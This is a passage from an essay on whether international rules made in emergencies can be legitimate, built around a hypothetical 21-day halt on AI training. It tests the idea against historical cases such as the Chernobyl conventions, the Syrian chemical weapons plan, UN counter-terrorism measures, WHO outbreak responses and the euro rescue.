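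Governments have also agreed on the trigger, the declaration of a pandemic emergency, before finishing the commitments it is supposed to activate. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, would give that declaration further legal effects. But according to WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*, states cannot sign the agreement until they adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reports that they were still negotiating the annex in September 2026. Reaching agreement outside an emergency can take years, even soon after a disaster that killed millions.

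### Consent before, during and after

Advance authorisation is one of three tools that can make up for missing participation. The other two are sunset clauses, which end a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it, and later ratification, in which parliaments decide whether to approve a rule that is already in force.

| Tool | When people have their say | Legitimacy it mainly supplies | What it leaves open |
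|---|---|---|---|
| Advance authorisation | Before the emergency | Input, and standards for judging what the body does | Whether people would accept this particular rule |
| Sunset clause | On a fixed date after the rule begins | Throughput, since supporters must defend the rule again | Who votes on renewal |
| Later ratification | Months or years after the rule begins | Input, and accountability to parliaments | What justifies the rule until then |

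Advance authorisation can also make rules fairer when governments don't know whom a rule will hurt. A town that might be flooded next year, or might have to help a flooded neighbour, has reason to make their mutual aid contract fair to both. This works less well for AI because everybody already knows which countries have the largest laboratories. It would work better for countries that might have a large laboratory ten years from now.

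With a sunset clause, a permanent member of the Security Council could end the halt by vetoing its renewal, but could no longer keep it in force by vetoing its repeal. This protects other countries from a permanent halt that serves the two governments that wrote it, but the halt might lapse while the danger was growing. That risk seems acceptable for the first few months, since the two governments could go on pausing their own laboratories.

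Later ratification needs a rule for parliaments that never vote. The Health Regulations treat silence as consent, so amendments bind every state that doesn't reject them by a deadline. The deadline for the 2024 amendments was ten months, and eleven states rejected them. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first, and they planned to withdraw their rejections afterwards. If ten months was too short for Germany, Canada and Brazil, a 90-day halt would expire long before many parliaments had considered it. The Council would have to renew the halt several times, or governments would have to accept approval by a parliamentary committee in the meantime.

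### Whether advance consent is a blank cheque

Critics can object that nobody really consents to a rule they haven't seen. On this view, advance authorisation has the same weakness as joining the UN, which some defenders of participation consider too general to count as consent to the halt.

But people can consent to a power without knowing exactly how someone will use it. A patient may allow her surgeon to remove any tumour found during an operation, though she would be unwise to allow whatever the surgeon thinks best. Her consent is valid because it specifies the purpose, the person and the limits. By this test, a pledge to pause certain training runs for a month when an agreed panel reports a specified danger is real consent. A general promise to follow emergency rules on AI gives the rule-makers almost unlimited power.

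Tight limits on a power may leave it unsuited to the emergency that actually happens. Governments seem willing to allow broad discretion when the power itself is weak. The Health Regulations gave the director-general broad discretion over when to declare an emergency, but little power to order anyone to do anything. Governments would probably want stricter triggers for a binding halt.

Consent also becomes outdated as governments and technology change. The periodic reaffirmation that Buchanan and Keohane propose would help, and the yearly exercises in Saskatchewan suggest an easy way to do it. Governments could rehearse a halt every year, learn whether the limit still made sense, and have a chance to withdraw their consent before an emergency.

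### Whether governments keep their promises

A government might promise in calm conditions to pause, then refuse when the time comes. The leading country would be the most tempted to refuse, because the panel would declare the threshold crossed just as that country's lead was about to become most valuable. A government that never expected to reach the threshold could also make generous promises without thinking about what keeping them would require.

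MacAskill replies that the leading country has selfish reasons to pause, since other countries would then be less likely to steal its models, interrupt its supply chain or attack it. Political leaders may also fear that explosive progress would undermine their own position. These reasons are plausible for a month's pause but much weaker for a treaty that gives up the lead. MacAskill also considers the worry that the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore whatever the convention agreed. He answers that it might comply anyway, or that the treaties could include guarantees, such as making further AI development an international project.

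The Health Regulations show how quickly a government's position can change even without a crisis. In January 2022 the United States submitted the proposals that set off the amendments. By the time a much reduced set of amendments entered into force in September 2025, the United States was one of four states that had rejected them for apparently political reasons. It was entitled to do so because it had never accepted the final text. But other governments would have reason to doubt an American pledge that depended on who was president.

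Governments can make such pledges harder to break by passing them into law beforehand, so that a pause begins automatically and ending it requires a public vote. They can also agree on inspections in advance and make each country's pause conditional on the others'. Neither measure would stop a government determined to break its pledge, but other states would find out sooner.

### Whether a rule in force biases the later vote

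Later votes are not a fair test of a rule if the rule has already changed what the voters stand to lose. Suppose a country values running its laboratory at 10 and the safety it would gain from a worldwide halt at 9. It would vote against the halt on day 21. Six months later its engineers have left, and the difficulty of restarting lowers the value of running the laboratory by 3, to 7. The country now votes to keep the halt, although it has learned nothing new about the danger and would still prefer that the halt had never begun.

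The bias can also go the other way, if six months without an accident persuade voters that the halt was unnecessary. A sunset clause doesn't remove either bias, but it prevents a rule from surviving merely because nobody acted to repeal it. Renewal can also become routine, so the WHO's final limit on temporary recommendations matters more than their three-month expiry. After that limit, the organisation must use a different procedure to issue standing recommendations.

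Governments could reduce the bias by compensating countries for the cost of restarting a laboratory, so that the later vote is closer to the choice they would have had at the start. The two governments could also publish, on day 21 and before anyone knows what the tests will find, which results would lead them to let the halt lapse.

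## How much participation fits into days or weeks

Making a rule in days may exclude only the usual forms of participation, such as long conferences and votes in parliament. Defenders of participation and people who judge rules by their results often assume that it must exclude most of those the rule binds, though they disagree about how much this matters. Whether speed has to exclude them is the first of three questions that divide the main views.

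A government's participation can be divided into six parts: getting notice that others are making a rule, being represented in the talks, having experts explain what the text would do, objecting while the text can still change, hearing reasons if others reject its objection, and possibly voting. A phone call is enough to notify a ministry, but not to make it understand a technical limit. Two fast agreements give some idea of how long each part takes.

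### The two conventions after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in the Soviet Union and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided that government experts should draft two treaties, one requiring governments to warn each other of nuclear accidents and the other organising emergency help.

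The experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) lists 62 states and ten international organisations, so just over half of the agency's 113 members took part. Only eight of the 62 states were African. The experts approved both texts by consensus, and a special session of the agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September, 153 days after the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), 94 delegations attended, there was no formal vote, and 50 countries signed at once.

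The notification convention requires a government to warn other countries "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border and affect their safety. The government must report the time and place, and what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. The assistance convention sets out how a country asks for help, who directs the helpers and who pays. The notification convention took effect a month after its adoption, and the assistance convention after five months.

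The hardest question was whether governments would also have to report accidents with nuclear weapons. India, France, Japan and four other countries proposed a convention covering every nuclear accident. The American expert said weapons accidents were not a significant enough hazard and that his government had security reasons for leaving them out. India's expert pointed out that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report.

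Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons. He then accepted an extra article that allows but does not require governments to report other accidents. The five nuclear powers separately promised to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbouring country.

The experts' final meeting lasted just under two hours, and 38 delegations used it to put their views on record. Iran's expert had threatened to block the consensus but let it pass. Italy wanted governments to report accidents even when no radiation crossed a border, and refused to join the consensus on which accidents the convention covered. It joined six weeks later, although it still objected.

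Luxembourg had no nuclear plants, but one of the world's largest stood near its border. Luxembourg refused to sign the assistance convention, partly because a country that caused an accident could charge its victims for helping them. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* lists Luxembourg in August 1987 under the notification convention but not under the assistance convention.

States took a real part in the drafting. Chile's expert thought the final texts were more comprehensive than the agency staff's first drafts and closer to what delegations wanted. Each state could also decide whether to be bound, a choice it would not have under the 21-day halt. Japan, for example, joined the consensus but did not sign until it had gone through its national procedures.

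Influence was less equal. India's expert complained that some countries could get away with what they wanted while the rest of the world conformed. The IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1987) covers the closing session, where Mexico's delegate spoke for the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries. He praised the coalition's moderation in letting others postpone discussion of its aims, and added that it was not easy to wait longer for what one considered one's due.

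Weaker countries stated their demands, but the hurry gave others a good excuse to postpone them. More time might not have helped the weaker countries much. The question of who should pay for cross-border damage was still open in March 1987, when an IAEA committee regarded a global convention on states' liability as a longer-term possibility.

### The plan for Syria's chemical weapons

The Syrian case was much faster and is closer to the 21-day case. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed many civilians, and the Syrian government soon faced threats of air strikes. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

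The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees that convention. Its Executive Council adopted a detailed plan on 27 September, 13 days after the framework. The UN Security Council (2013) welcomed both in a resolution passed the same day.

The plan, the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), gave Syria seven days to provide a full list of its chemicals, munitions and sites. Inspectors would start by 1 October and could enter any site. Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else by mid-2014. If it fell behind, the Executive Council would meet within 24 hours. The Council left the more detailed requirements for later and settled them on 15 November.

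A surprising number of countries took part. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, and its *Report of the Thirty-Third Meeting of the Executive Council* (2013) lists statements by 26 delegations and four observers. Nigeria spoke for the African states and Ireland for the European Union. The Council also invited Syria, for which the convention had not yet entered into force.

These speakers probably had little influence on the plan. The disarmament website The Trench published the draft in *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction* before the meeting, which was due to start at 10 p.m. The draft already contained the mid-2014 deadline from the American and Russian framework. After a delay, the Council adopted the decision at 12:38 a.m., according to Agence France-Presse's *Chemical watchdog adopts Syrian disarmament plan*. The meeting continued on 3 October,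 so some of the statements may have come after the decision.

The results were mixed. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* reports that Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and that all the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 were later destroyed. But Syria had hidden part of its programme, and the OPCW later found that government forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. By 2026, inspectors had resolved only seven of the 26 questions they had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014.

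President Bashar Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into places they could not enter before. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria had declared 26 locations in 2013, and the OPCW has reason to believe there are about 100 more.

Slower talks would hardly have made Assad's government more honest, and they might have left 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in a country at war. The weapons it hid are therefore weak evidence against acting fast, but they do suggest that a halt to AI training would need inspectors for years, even if governments agreed on it quickly.

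The plan also required much less of other countries than the halt would. Its main duties fell on one state, which had agreed to join the convention, though only to avoid air strikes. Other states just had to let the OPCW do its work and, if they wished, help pay for it. They had little reason to insist on a larger say, and the decision also included an assurance that it set no precedent. Governments whose own laboratories had to stop work under the halt would be harder to satisfy.

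### How long each part took

| Part of participation | Chernobyl conventions | Syrian plan |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 61 days between the board's decision and the first drafting meeting | At most 13 days after the framework |
| Representation | 62 states drafted, 94 delegations adopted | 41 Council members, some speaking for whole regions |
| Access to expertise | Four weeks of expert talks, with drafts from the agency's staff | The OPCW's existing staff and inspectors |
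| A chance to object | Four weeks of drafting, then six more before adoption | Days at most, and perhaps only hours for the final text |
| Reasons in reply | During the four weeks of drafting | Unclear |
| A vote | Consensus at a three-day session | One night |

Notice, representation and voting can be very quick when governments already have diplomats attached to a standing body. The Executive Council's promise to meet within 24 hours depended on these diplomats. A country without diplomats there would depend on a regional spokesman, who can pass on an objection only if someone has already worked it out.

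Expertise and reasoned replies took much longer. The Chernobyl experts needed 26 days for two fairly modest treaties, which is longer than the whole 21-day case, and governments had two months to prepare beforehand. So neither the Chernobyl treaties nor the Syrian plan shows that a large group of states can draft a rule together in 21 days. Many states were present for the Syrian plan, but two others had already settled the main points.

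As a middle course, a small group could write the text and give other governments a few days to comment and a right to an answer. Those governments would not share in the drafting, but they would still get notice, a chance to object and reasons. Neither case tested this properly. The final two hours in Vienna show how quickly delegations can state objections to a text they have studied for weeks, but they are little evidence of how quickly a delegation could do so with a text it had just received.

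### Work done before the crisis

Both agreements relied heavily on earlier work. Watanabe traces the Chernobyl conventions to a 1963 agreement between four Nordic countries and the IAEA, and to model agreements that the agency circulated in 1967. In 1984 and 1985, the agency published guidelines on emergency help and on reporting accidents. The Soviet Union helped draft the reporting guidelines, which became the basis of the notification convention.

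The agency's staff then turned this material into draft treaties before the experts met. The American expert recalled that his government had proposed such agreements in 1981, but other countries had not been ready for them until the last few months. Most of the technical thinking had been done over the previous two decades, and the disaster made governments willing to accept obligations.

In the Syrian case, governments did not need a new treaty because the Chemical Weapons Convention already defined the weapons, banned them and provided for inspections. It also authorized the Executive Council to decide how a state that joined late should destroy its stockpile. Syria agreed to apply the convention provisionally, so its duties began at once. The main things left to decide were a faster timetable and who would do the work. The Council let the OPCW's staff rehire former inspectors on short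 contracts.

Some participation can also happen before the crisis, through earlier work. A government that had used the 1985 guidelines knew roughly what a duty to report would involve. But AI has no treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention and no international inspectors, so governments would have to create both during the crisis or settle for a much simpler rule.

The country with the day-30 laboratory might also gain little from earlier drafts if they left the limit blank. The Chernobyl conventions similarly did not define how large a release had to be to count as significant for another country's safety. Switzerland, Portugal and Canada complained about this, but the experts left the number open and asked for further work. They could do that because a duty to give warning is useful even if it is vague, whereas nobody can obey or inspect a halt that doesn't specify a limit.

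### More than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments can also talk for years without giving most countries what they want. United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, have gone on for more than a decade. In November 2026 governments extended the talks by two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. They agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

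Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on such rules, and activists said most countries supported work towards a treaty. But the talks take place under a convention whose 128 member states decide everything by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Activists mainly blamed Russia and the United States. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy".

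These talks do very well on the six parts of participation. Every member state has had years of notice, a seat, access to outside experts and the power to block a text. Most still do not have the treaty they want, because the states with the most advanced weapons can also block a text.

The consensus rule can't be the whole explanation, since the Chernobyl experts also worked by consensus. In 1986 the strongest states wanted an agreement, partly to restore public confidence in nuclear energy, and the others could accept one that didn't fully cover nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons with a similar exemption for weapons would have nothing left to regulate.

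Weaker states' influence seems to depend more on whether powerful states need their cooperation than on the number of days available, so slowing down may not be enough to protect them. Haste can still harm them, because a weaker state without enough time may miss a clause that the others would have changed if it had asked.

### Asking the public within days

Scharpf's input legitimacy requires governments to participate and citizens to have some way to influence their governments. Elections are too slow for a rule made in days, but newer methods might be faster. In a deliberative poll, organisers bring together a random sample of people, brief them, let them discuss the question and put it to experts, and then compare their views before and after. Online dialogues do something similar with larger groups, and AI systems can help by translating and sorting what people write.

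*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for such processes, the Democracy Levels framework, which grades how much power an authority has handed over. The last column of the table applies the framework to the halt.

| Level | What the public process does | What this could mean for the halt |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The two governments decide alone |
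| L1 | Informs the authority | A citizens' panel gives advice, which the two governments interpret as they like |
| L2 | Writes a decision that applies unless the authority amends or vetoes it in a way fixed beforehand | The panel writes the terms for compensating laboratories |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel decides whether the halt continues after 90 days |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition occurs | Any halt triggers a panel, whether or not the governments want one |
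| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | Public bodies that check one another control the whole procedure |

Ovadya and colleagues also grade the quality of a process, including whether the participants represent the population, understand the issue and really deliberate, and whether outsiders can follow what happened. They warn that giving a poor process binding power can lock in a bad decision. An authority must also be able to bind itself, and the public must know about the process and trust it.

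Most existing experiments transfer little power to participants. The AI company Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for an AI system to follow. It trained a research model on a lightly edited version of the results and used one of the principles in training a model it released. The group informed Anthropic's decisions but did not make them, so the experiment belongs at about L1. It also drew on a single country, so it is weak evidence about what a worldwide panel could do under a deadline.

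Ovadya and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that run or promote democratic processes, make a general case for such processes. They don't show how quickly anyone could run a good one in dozens of countries. Even if the discussion took only a weekend, organisers would first have to decide what question to ask, recruit participants, and prepare and translate material that both supporters and opponents of the halt considered fair.

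They could do much of this in advance by keeping a standing panel, replacing some of its members each year and training the rest in the basics of AI. But they could write the briefing on the particular danger only once it appeared. The briefing's writers would also need to see evidence that the two governments might want to classify, and a panel that heard only the unclassified part might reach a confident judgement about the wrong question.

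AI systems could translate comments and summarise thousands of them within hours. If the proposed rule is a halt to AI training, using a model from a company that would have to stop creates a conflict of interest. Organisers could reduce this problem by using several models from different developers and having people check a random sample of the summaries.

With no preparation, 21 days would probably allow L1 at best, since the two governments would choose the question and decide what to do with the answer. L4 is conceivable if governments agree beforehand that any halt triggers a panel whose decision binds them on one narrow matter. The panel would have much more time in the first 90 days of the halt than in the 21 days before it. Ovadya and colleagues note that a process can also be binding for a limited period or until a set condition is met, which would suit a temporary rule.

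### A timed rehearsal

Two cases are too few to settle whether speed excludes participation. Both come from the small group of crises in which governments reached an agreement, and both had unusually good preparation. If other governments tried to include everyone and ran out of time, they would have left no treaty to study. Researchers also cannot test whether two more months for objections would have changed the Syrian plan of September 2013.

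A rehearsal would provide better evidence. Twenty foreign ministries from small states could receive a draft of the halt with five hidden flaws. One flaw might let developers split a large run into smaller ones, and another might implicitly exempt military laboratories. Ten ministries would get the text on day 1 and ten on day 15. Half of each group could call on a shared team of independent specialists. Another group of ministries would have 90 days.

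The organisers would count how many flaws each ministry found by its deadline, how many of its objections got a reasoned answer, and how many led to a change in the text. If ministries with early notice and specialists found four of the five flaws in 21 days, and those with 90 days found no more, short deadlines would seem to rule out only the usual forms of participation. If the ministries with early notice and specialists found only one or two, the lack of time itself would be keeping them from participating usefully. The comparison would also show whether it is better to pay for specialists or to send the text out two weeks sooner.

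People playing the two powerful governments might be more generous in a rehearsal than in a crisis, because they would have nothing to lose by accepting a change. Real negotiators from countries with large laboratories should therefore play these parts, instructed to protect their countries' companies and share only the evidence their governments would release.

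## What became of earlier rules made in haste

The second question dividing the main views is whether hasty rules achieve what their makers promised and whether anyone corrects their faults. People who judge rules by their results can defend hasty rules only if those rules work reasonably often, and Buchanan and Keohane's exception for extraordinary circumstances depends on later correction.

Four cases offer some evidence: the Security Council's counter-terrorism resolution of 2001, its blacklists of terrorism suspects, the WHO's handling of two outbreaks, and the rescue of the euro in 2010. A fault in a hasty rule is corrected only when the rule stops causing the harm or the people it harmed get a remedy. Making the rule lawful afterwards is not enough.

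### Resolution 1373

The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on the United States. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), the meeting began at 10:50 p.m. and ended at 10:53. Nobody debated the text in public that night. Council members usually settle a text in private before they vote, so the meeting's length is little indication of how long they had negotiated.

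The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, deny them safe haven and control its borders effectively. A 1999 treaty already dealt with terrorist financing, but it bound only the states that chose to join it. The resolution urged states to join the treaty, and its own orders applied whether or not they did.

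Governments had 90 days to report to a committee of the Council's own members on what they had done. Later that autumn, foreign ministers meeting in the Council called for "urgent steps" to carry out the resolution (UN News, *Security Council calls for urgent steps to thwart terrorist menace*). National reports could show that a state had passed a law or frozen an account, but not how many attacks this had prevented, and the committee's task was only to monitor compliance. The resolution's output legitimacy therefore rests largely on the plausible idea that terrorists with less money do less harm.

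The resolution does not define terrorism, so each government could decide which acts to punish, including governments that call peaceful opponents terrorists. The text mentions human rights only once, in a clause on refugees. Freezing accounts could also hurt families who live on money from relatives abroad, which is the problem Kuo raises. These harms are hard to measure because national laws caused them, and some governments would have passed such laws anyway.

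The resolution has no end date, and its duties still apply 25 years later. The Council later told states to respect human rights law while fighting terrorism, in Resolution 1456 of 2003, and described the kind of acts it had in mind, in Resolution 1566 of 2004. Neither resolution gave anyone a way to challenge a national law that went too far. The Council used the same method again in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Kreuder-Sonnen's article for E-International Relations reports that supporters of the new resolution dismissed objections based on the UN Charter as "legal niceties".

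### The blacklists and the Kadi case

The blacklists began in 1999 as sanctions on the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, and soon covered Osama bin Laden and his associates. After the attacks of 2001, a committee of Council members added new names within weeks. In January 2002, 127 days after the attacks, the Council adopted Resolution 1390, which applied the sanctions to everyone on the list wherever they were. That was slower than the 21-day case, so the haste was mainly in the decisions about individuals.

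Every state had to freeze a listed person's money. The person had no right to see the evidence, argue against it or appeal. The lists probably kept some money from terrorist groups, but outsiders could not judge how accurate the lists were, because governments gave little public explanation for the names they proposed. In 2009 a Canadian court compared the system to Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose main character never learns what he is accused of.

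Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, was added to the list in October 2001 and challenged the freeze in the European Union's courts. At first only a few campaign groups opposed the system. According to E-International Relations, they were later joined by a group of states, many international lawyers and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments.

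In 2008 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled for Kadi. It could not annul the Security Council's decision, so it struck down the European regulation implementing it, partly because Kadi had had no chance to defend himself. The UN Charter still required European governments to freeze Kadi's money, but European law might soon forbid them to do so. Two of these governments, Britain and France, held permanent seats on the Council.

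In December 2009 the Council created the Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer who gathers information about a listed person, hears from them and reports to the committee. From 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name took effect unless the whole committee rejected it or a member took the matter to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, and the Court ruled for him again in 2013.

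Kadi's case shows that outsiders can make the Council correct a fault, but the Council took eight years to create an Ombudsperson and almost eleven to take Kadi off the list. The Ombudsperson is not a court, and the office covers only one of the Council's sanctions lists, the one for people linked to al-Qaida and the Islamic State.

### SARS and swine flu

SARS, a new and often deadly form of pneumonia, appeared in China in November 2002. Under the rules of the time, the WHO could issue recommendations only after a state had reported an outbreak, and only for a short list of diseases such as cholera and plague. Its officials had been trying to widen these rules since the mid-1990s, with little progress.

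Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe how the WHO went beyond its mandate during the SARS outbreak. Chinese officials at first denied the outbreak, but the WHO learned of it from other sources and issued its first global alert in March 2003. In April it began to warn travellers against visiting the worst affected parts of China, Hong Kong and Canada, although it had no authority to do so, and it publicly criticised China for withholding information. Authorities in the places it named protested about the economic damage, but they also worked to meet the WHO's conditions for lifting the warnings.

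SARS reached about 32 countries, killed fewer than 1,000 people and was under control within months. This is the best result of the four cases, though it is uncertain how much the WHO contributed. The disease was not very contagious, which made it easier to stop.

The success also ended the long dispute over the rules. In 2005 member states adopted new International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007. The regulations covered all threats to international health and let the WHO use reports from non-government sources. By adopting them, member states gave, two years late, the consent that the WHO had lacked for its travel warnings. Those warnings had ended long before, so the new rules did not correct a continuing harm.

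The WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared the first international emergency under the new rules on 25 April 2009. Doctors in Mexico had observed the first cases of a new influenza in March, and the country had confirmed more than 60 deaths by mid-April. On 11 June, 47 days after declaring the emergency, Chan declared a pandemic. A committee of experts advised her, but the WHO disclosed only the chair's name, to protect the members from outside influence. In early May it had also removed severity from the definition of a pandemic on its website, without public discussion.

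According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 22 European governments had advance contracts to buy vaccine if the WHO declared a pandemic, and the declaration directly activated 11 of them. These governments had to buy large amounts of vaccine that they never used. Most poorer countries could not afford any, and demand from rich countries reduced the available supply.

The decision could have been right even though the vaccine went unused, just as insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down. Keeping the committee's names secret is harder to defend. When the WHO published them in August 2010, journalists found that many members had close ties to companies that had profited from the emergency.

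The criticism had some effect. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly held an inquiry in 2010 and called for more openness. The WHO's own review committee reported in 2011 that it had found no direct evidence that companies had influenced the decisions, but it criticised the secrecy and the poor handling of conflicts of interest. The director-general had appointed the reviewers, so they were not fully independent, although they heard outside critics in public. Member states endorsed the findings, and the WHO published new pandemic guidance in 2013.

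### The euro rescue

In early 2010 Greece seemed likely to run out of money to pay its debts, and for a few months it looked as if other governments might not help. By May, Scharpf writes, the German government saw the Greek debt crisis as a threat to the euro itself, because a default could ruin French and German banks and spread to other countries. Euro-area governments then agreed on rescue loans within days, despite a treaty clause against bailing one another out. They were partly responsible for the haste, because they had watched the crisis grow since the winter.

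The loans came with conditions, including spending cuts, public-sector layoffs and higher taxes on consumption. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF (the troika) supervised them. Before Portugal's election in 2011, every party with a chance of governing had to promise to carry out the programme whatever the result. Parliaments in the lending countries had little choice either, because governments presented them with agreements that would have been too damaging to reject.

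Scharpf thinks the rescue destroyed the input legitimacy that the European Union drew from its member states. Before the crisis, voters could hold their own government to account for European rules, since it had helped to make them and had to carry them out. After May 2010, Greek voters could still remove their own government, but not the German chancellor or the head of the European Central Bank, who had visibly helped set the terms of the rescue.

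He is almost as critical of output legitimacy. In July 2012, he argued that claims of good results had lost most of their plausibility after more than two years of failure. The loans reduced governments' borrowing costs, but the cuts shrank already depressed economies, and unemployment rose to levels not seen since the 1930s. By his account, Europe gave up participation without getting the results that were supposed to justify the loss.

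The verdict on results may have come too early. In the same month, Mario Draghi, then head of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, and no country has left it. But the euro's survival does not show that the rescue's harsh conditions were necessary. Scharpf suggested that direct loans from the central bank would have spared taxpayers in the lending countries and allowed milder terms. If such loans were feasible, the rescue's comparative benefit is also doubtful.

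Governments first reacted by making the rules stricter. A regulation of November 2011 lets the Commission seek penalties against countries with large economic imbalances, and a penalty stands unless a large majority of governments votes against it. A treaty of March 2012 required balanced-budget rules in national law.

European governments changed direction only in the next emergency. Schmidt (2024), in *Power and Legitimacy During Emergency Politics*, describes how they suspended the common budget rules during the COVID-19 pandemic and agreed within months to borrow together. Kuo sees the pandemic relief as a sign that opinion was turning against austerity. The change came ten years late for a Greek worker who lost her job in 2010. Governments seem to have acted because a new crisis had hit all of them, rather than because anyone had held them responsible for the last one.

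### Which faults governments corrected

| Case | Trigger and time to decision | Who took part | What it achieved | Main harm | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 | Attacks of September 2001; 17 days | 15 Council members | National laws and asset freezes; effect on attacks unknown | Lasting duties with no definition of terrorism | Additions in 2003 and 2004; duties unchanged |
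| Blacklists | The same attacks; weeks for the first new names | A committee of Council members | Frozen money; accuracy hard to judge | Sanctions without a hearing | Ombudsperson after 8 years |
| SARS | New disease in November 2002; about 4 months to the global alert | WHO officials | Outbreak under control within months | Economic losses in places under travel warnings | States approved the powers after 2 years |
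| 2009 influenza | New virus in March 2009; up to 2 months to an emergency, about 3 to a pandemic | The director-general and a secret committee | Early warning of a mild pandemic | Unused vaccine and undisclosed conflicts of interest | Critical review after 2 years, new guidance after 4 |
| Euro rescue | Greek debt crisis in early 2010; months of hesitation, then days | Euro-area governments, the Commission, the central bank and the IMF | The euro survived | Mass unemployment, and elections that could not change policy | Stricter rules first; change of direction after 10 years |

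Rules seem to have been corrected faster when the people they harmed could penalize the institution responsible. The size of the harm did not determine the speed. Unemployment in southern Europe hurt far more people than unused vaccine did, but the policy took much longer to change. The European countries that had bought the vaccine could put pressure on the WHO through a parliamentary inquiry and their votes as member states, and Kadi could go to court. Greek voters could punish only their own government, and a family that lost its income because of a law passed under Resolution 1373 had no obvious way to challenge the Council.

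Public criticism was enough to change the WHO's procedures, but the Security Council gave way on the blacklists only after a court threatened European cooperation with the sanctions. Powerful states rarely forced a correction, since most of the Council's permanent members wanted to keep the blacklists as they were and lenders had shaped the conditions of the euro rescue. Courts did not always help either. Scharpf mentions that constitutional courts intervened in the euro rescue, but he thinks national parliaments still had to agree.

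These institutions also corrected procedures more readily than they repaired damage. The Ombudsperson can get a person removed from the list but cannot make up for the years he spent without access to his money. The new WHO guidance did not recover money already spent on vaccines. These corrections protect people who might be harmed later, but they leave the first victims with most of their losses.

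The delays in correction change the result of the invented calculation that weighed deliberation against delay, in which correction reduced the harm of a bad rule from 10 units to 2. If the harm builds up evenly over ten years, correction after two years leaves 2 units, as the calculation assumed, but correction after eight years leaves 8. With correction after eight years and the lower daily risk, the expected losses are about 2.5 if governments act after 3 days, 2.2 after 21 and 5.2 after 90, so 21 days is best again. Acting after 3 days is better than acting after 21 only if governments correct a bad rule within about six years.

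The response to the 2009 influenza pandemic would pass this test, but the blacklists would not. A halt to AI training is a harder case, because much of its harm would come in the first year, as engineers left and companies lost their funding. Governments would have to correct a badly set limit within months, which none of these institutions managed to do.

### Permanent powers and limited ones

Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* compares six cases, largely the same ones as here, but counts the euro loans and the central bank's purchases of government debt separately. In four cases the organisation kept its new power: the Council's general lawmaking, the two euro measures and the WHO's powers from SARS. In the other two, the blacklists and the 2009 influenza, opponents secured limits on the power. He finds his theory of ratchet and rollback explains all six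 outcomes very well, though it still needs testing on cases he did not choose.

Vabulas (2020), reviewing Christian Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), points out that a permanent power that looks like a ratchet may simply be a reform, if the ordinary procedures were never good enough for emergencies. The regulations adopted after SARS fit this description well, because they filled a gap that officials had known about for years and member states negotiated them before they took effect. Resolution 1373 fits it badly, because states outside the Security Council never got to decide whether the Council should make general laws.

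A power can also remain seriously flawed after its opponents have limited it. The director-general still both declares a health emergency and chooses the response. The Council still freezes people's money on evidence that they may not see in full. So governments cannot judge how often hasty rules turn out well just by counting four permanent powers and two limited ones. Kreuder-Sonnen asks separately whether the organisation was right to take the power, whether the later change came about legitimately and whether the lasting arrangement is legitimate. His answers differ from case to case, but he is sceptical overall.

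Vabulas also worries that, if people resist large changes but accept small ones, an organisation could gain a great deal of authority through a series of modest decisions that nobody examines closely. Reviewers of the halt would therefore need to compare each new limit with both the previous one and the original.

### How to audit an emergency measure

These cases are hard to compare fairly without a common method. Schmidt offers one in her 2024 paper for REGROUP, a European research project on governing after the pandemic. She adapts the "democratic audit", a set of standards for judging how democratically a government acts, and draws on a version for emergencies by the political scientists John Erik Fossum and Christopher Lord.

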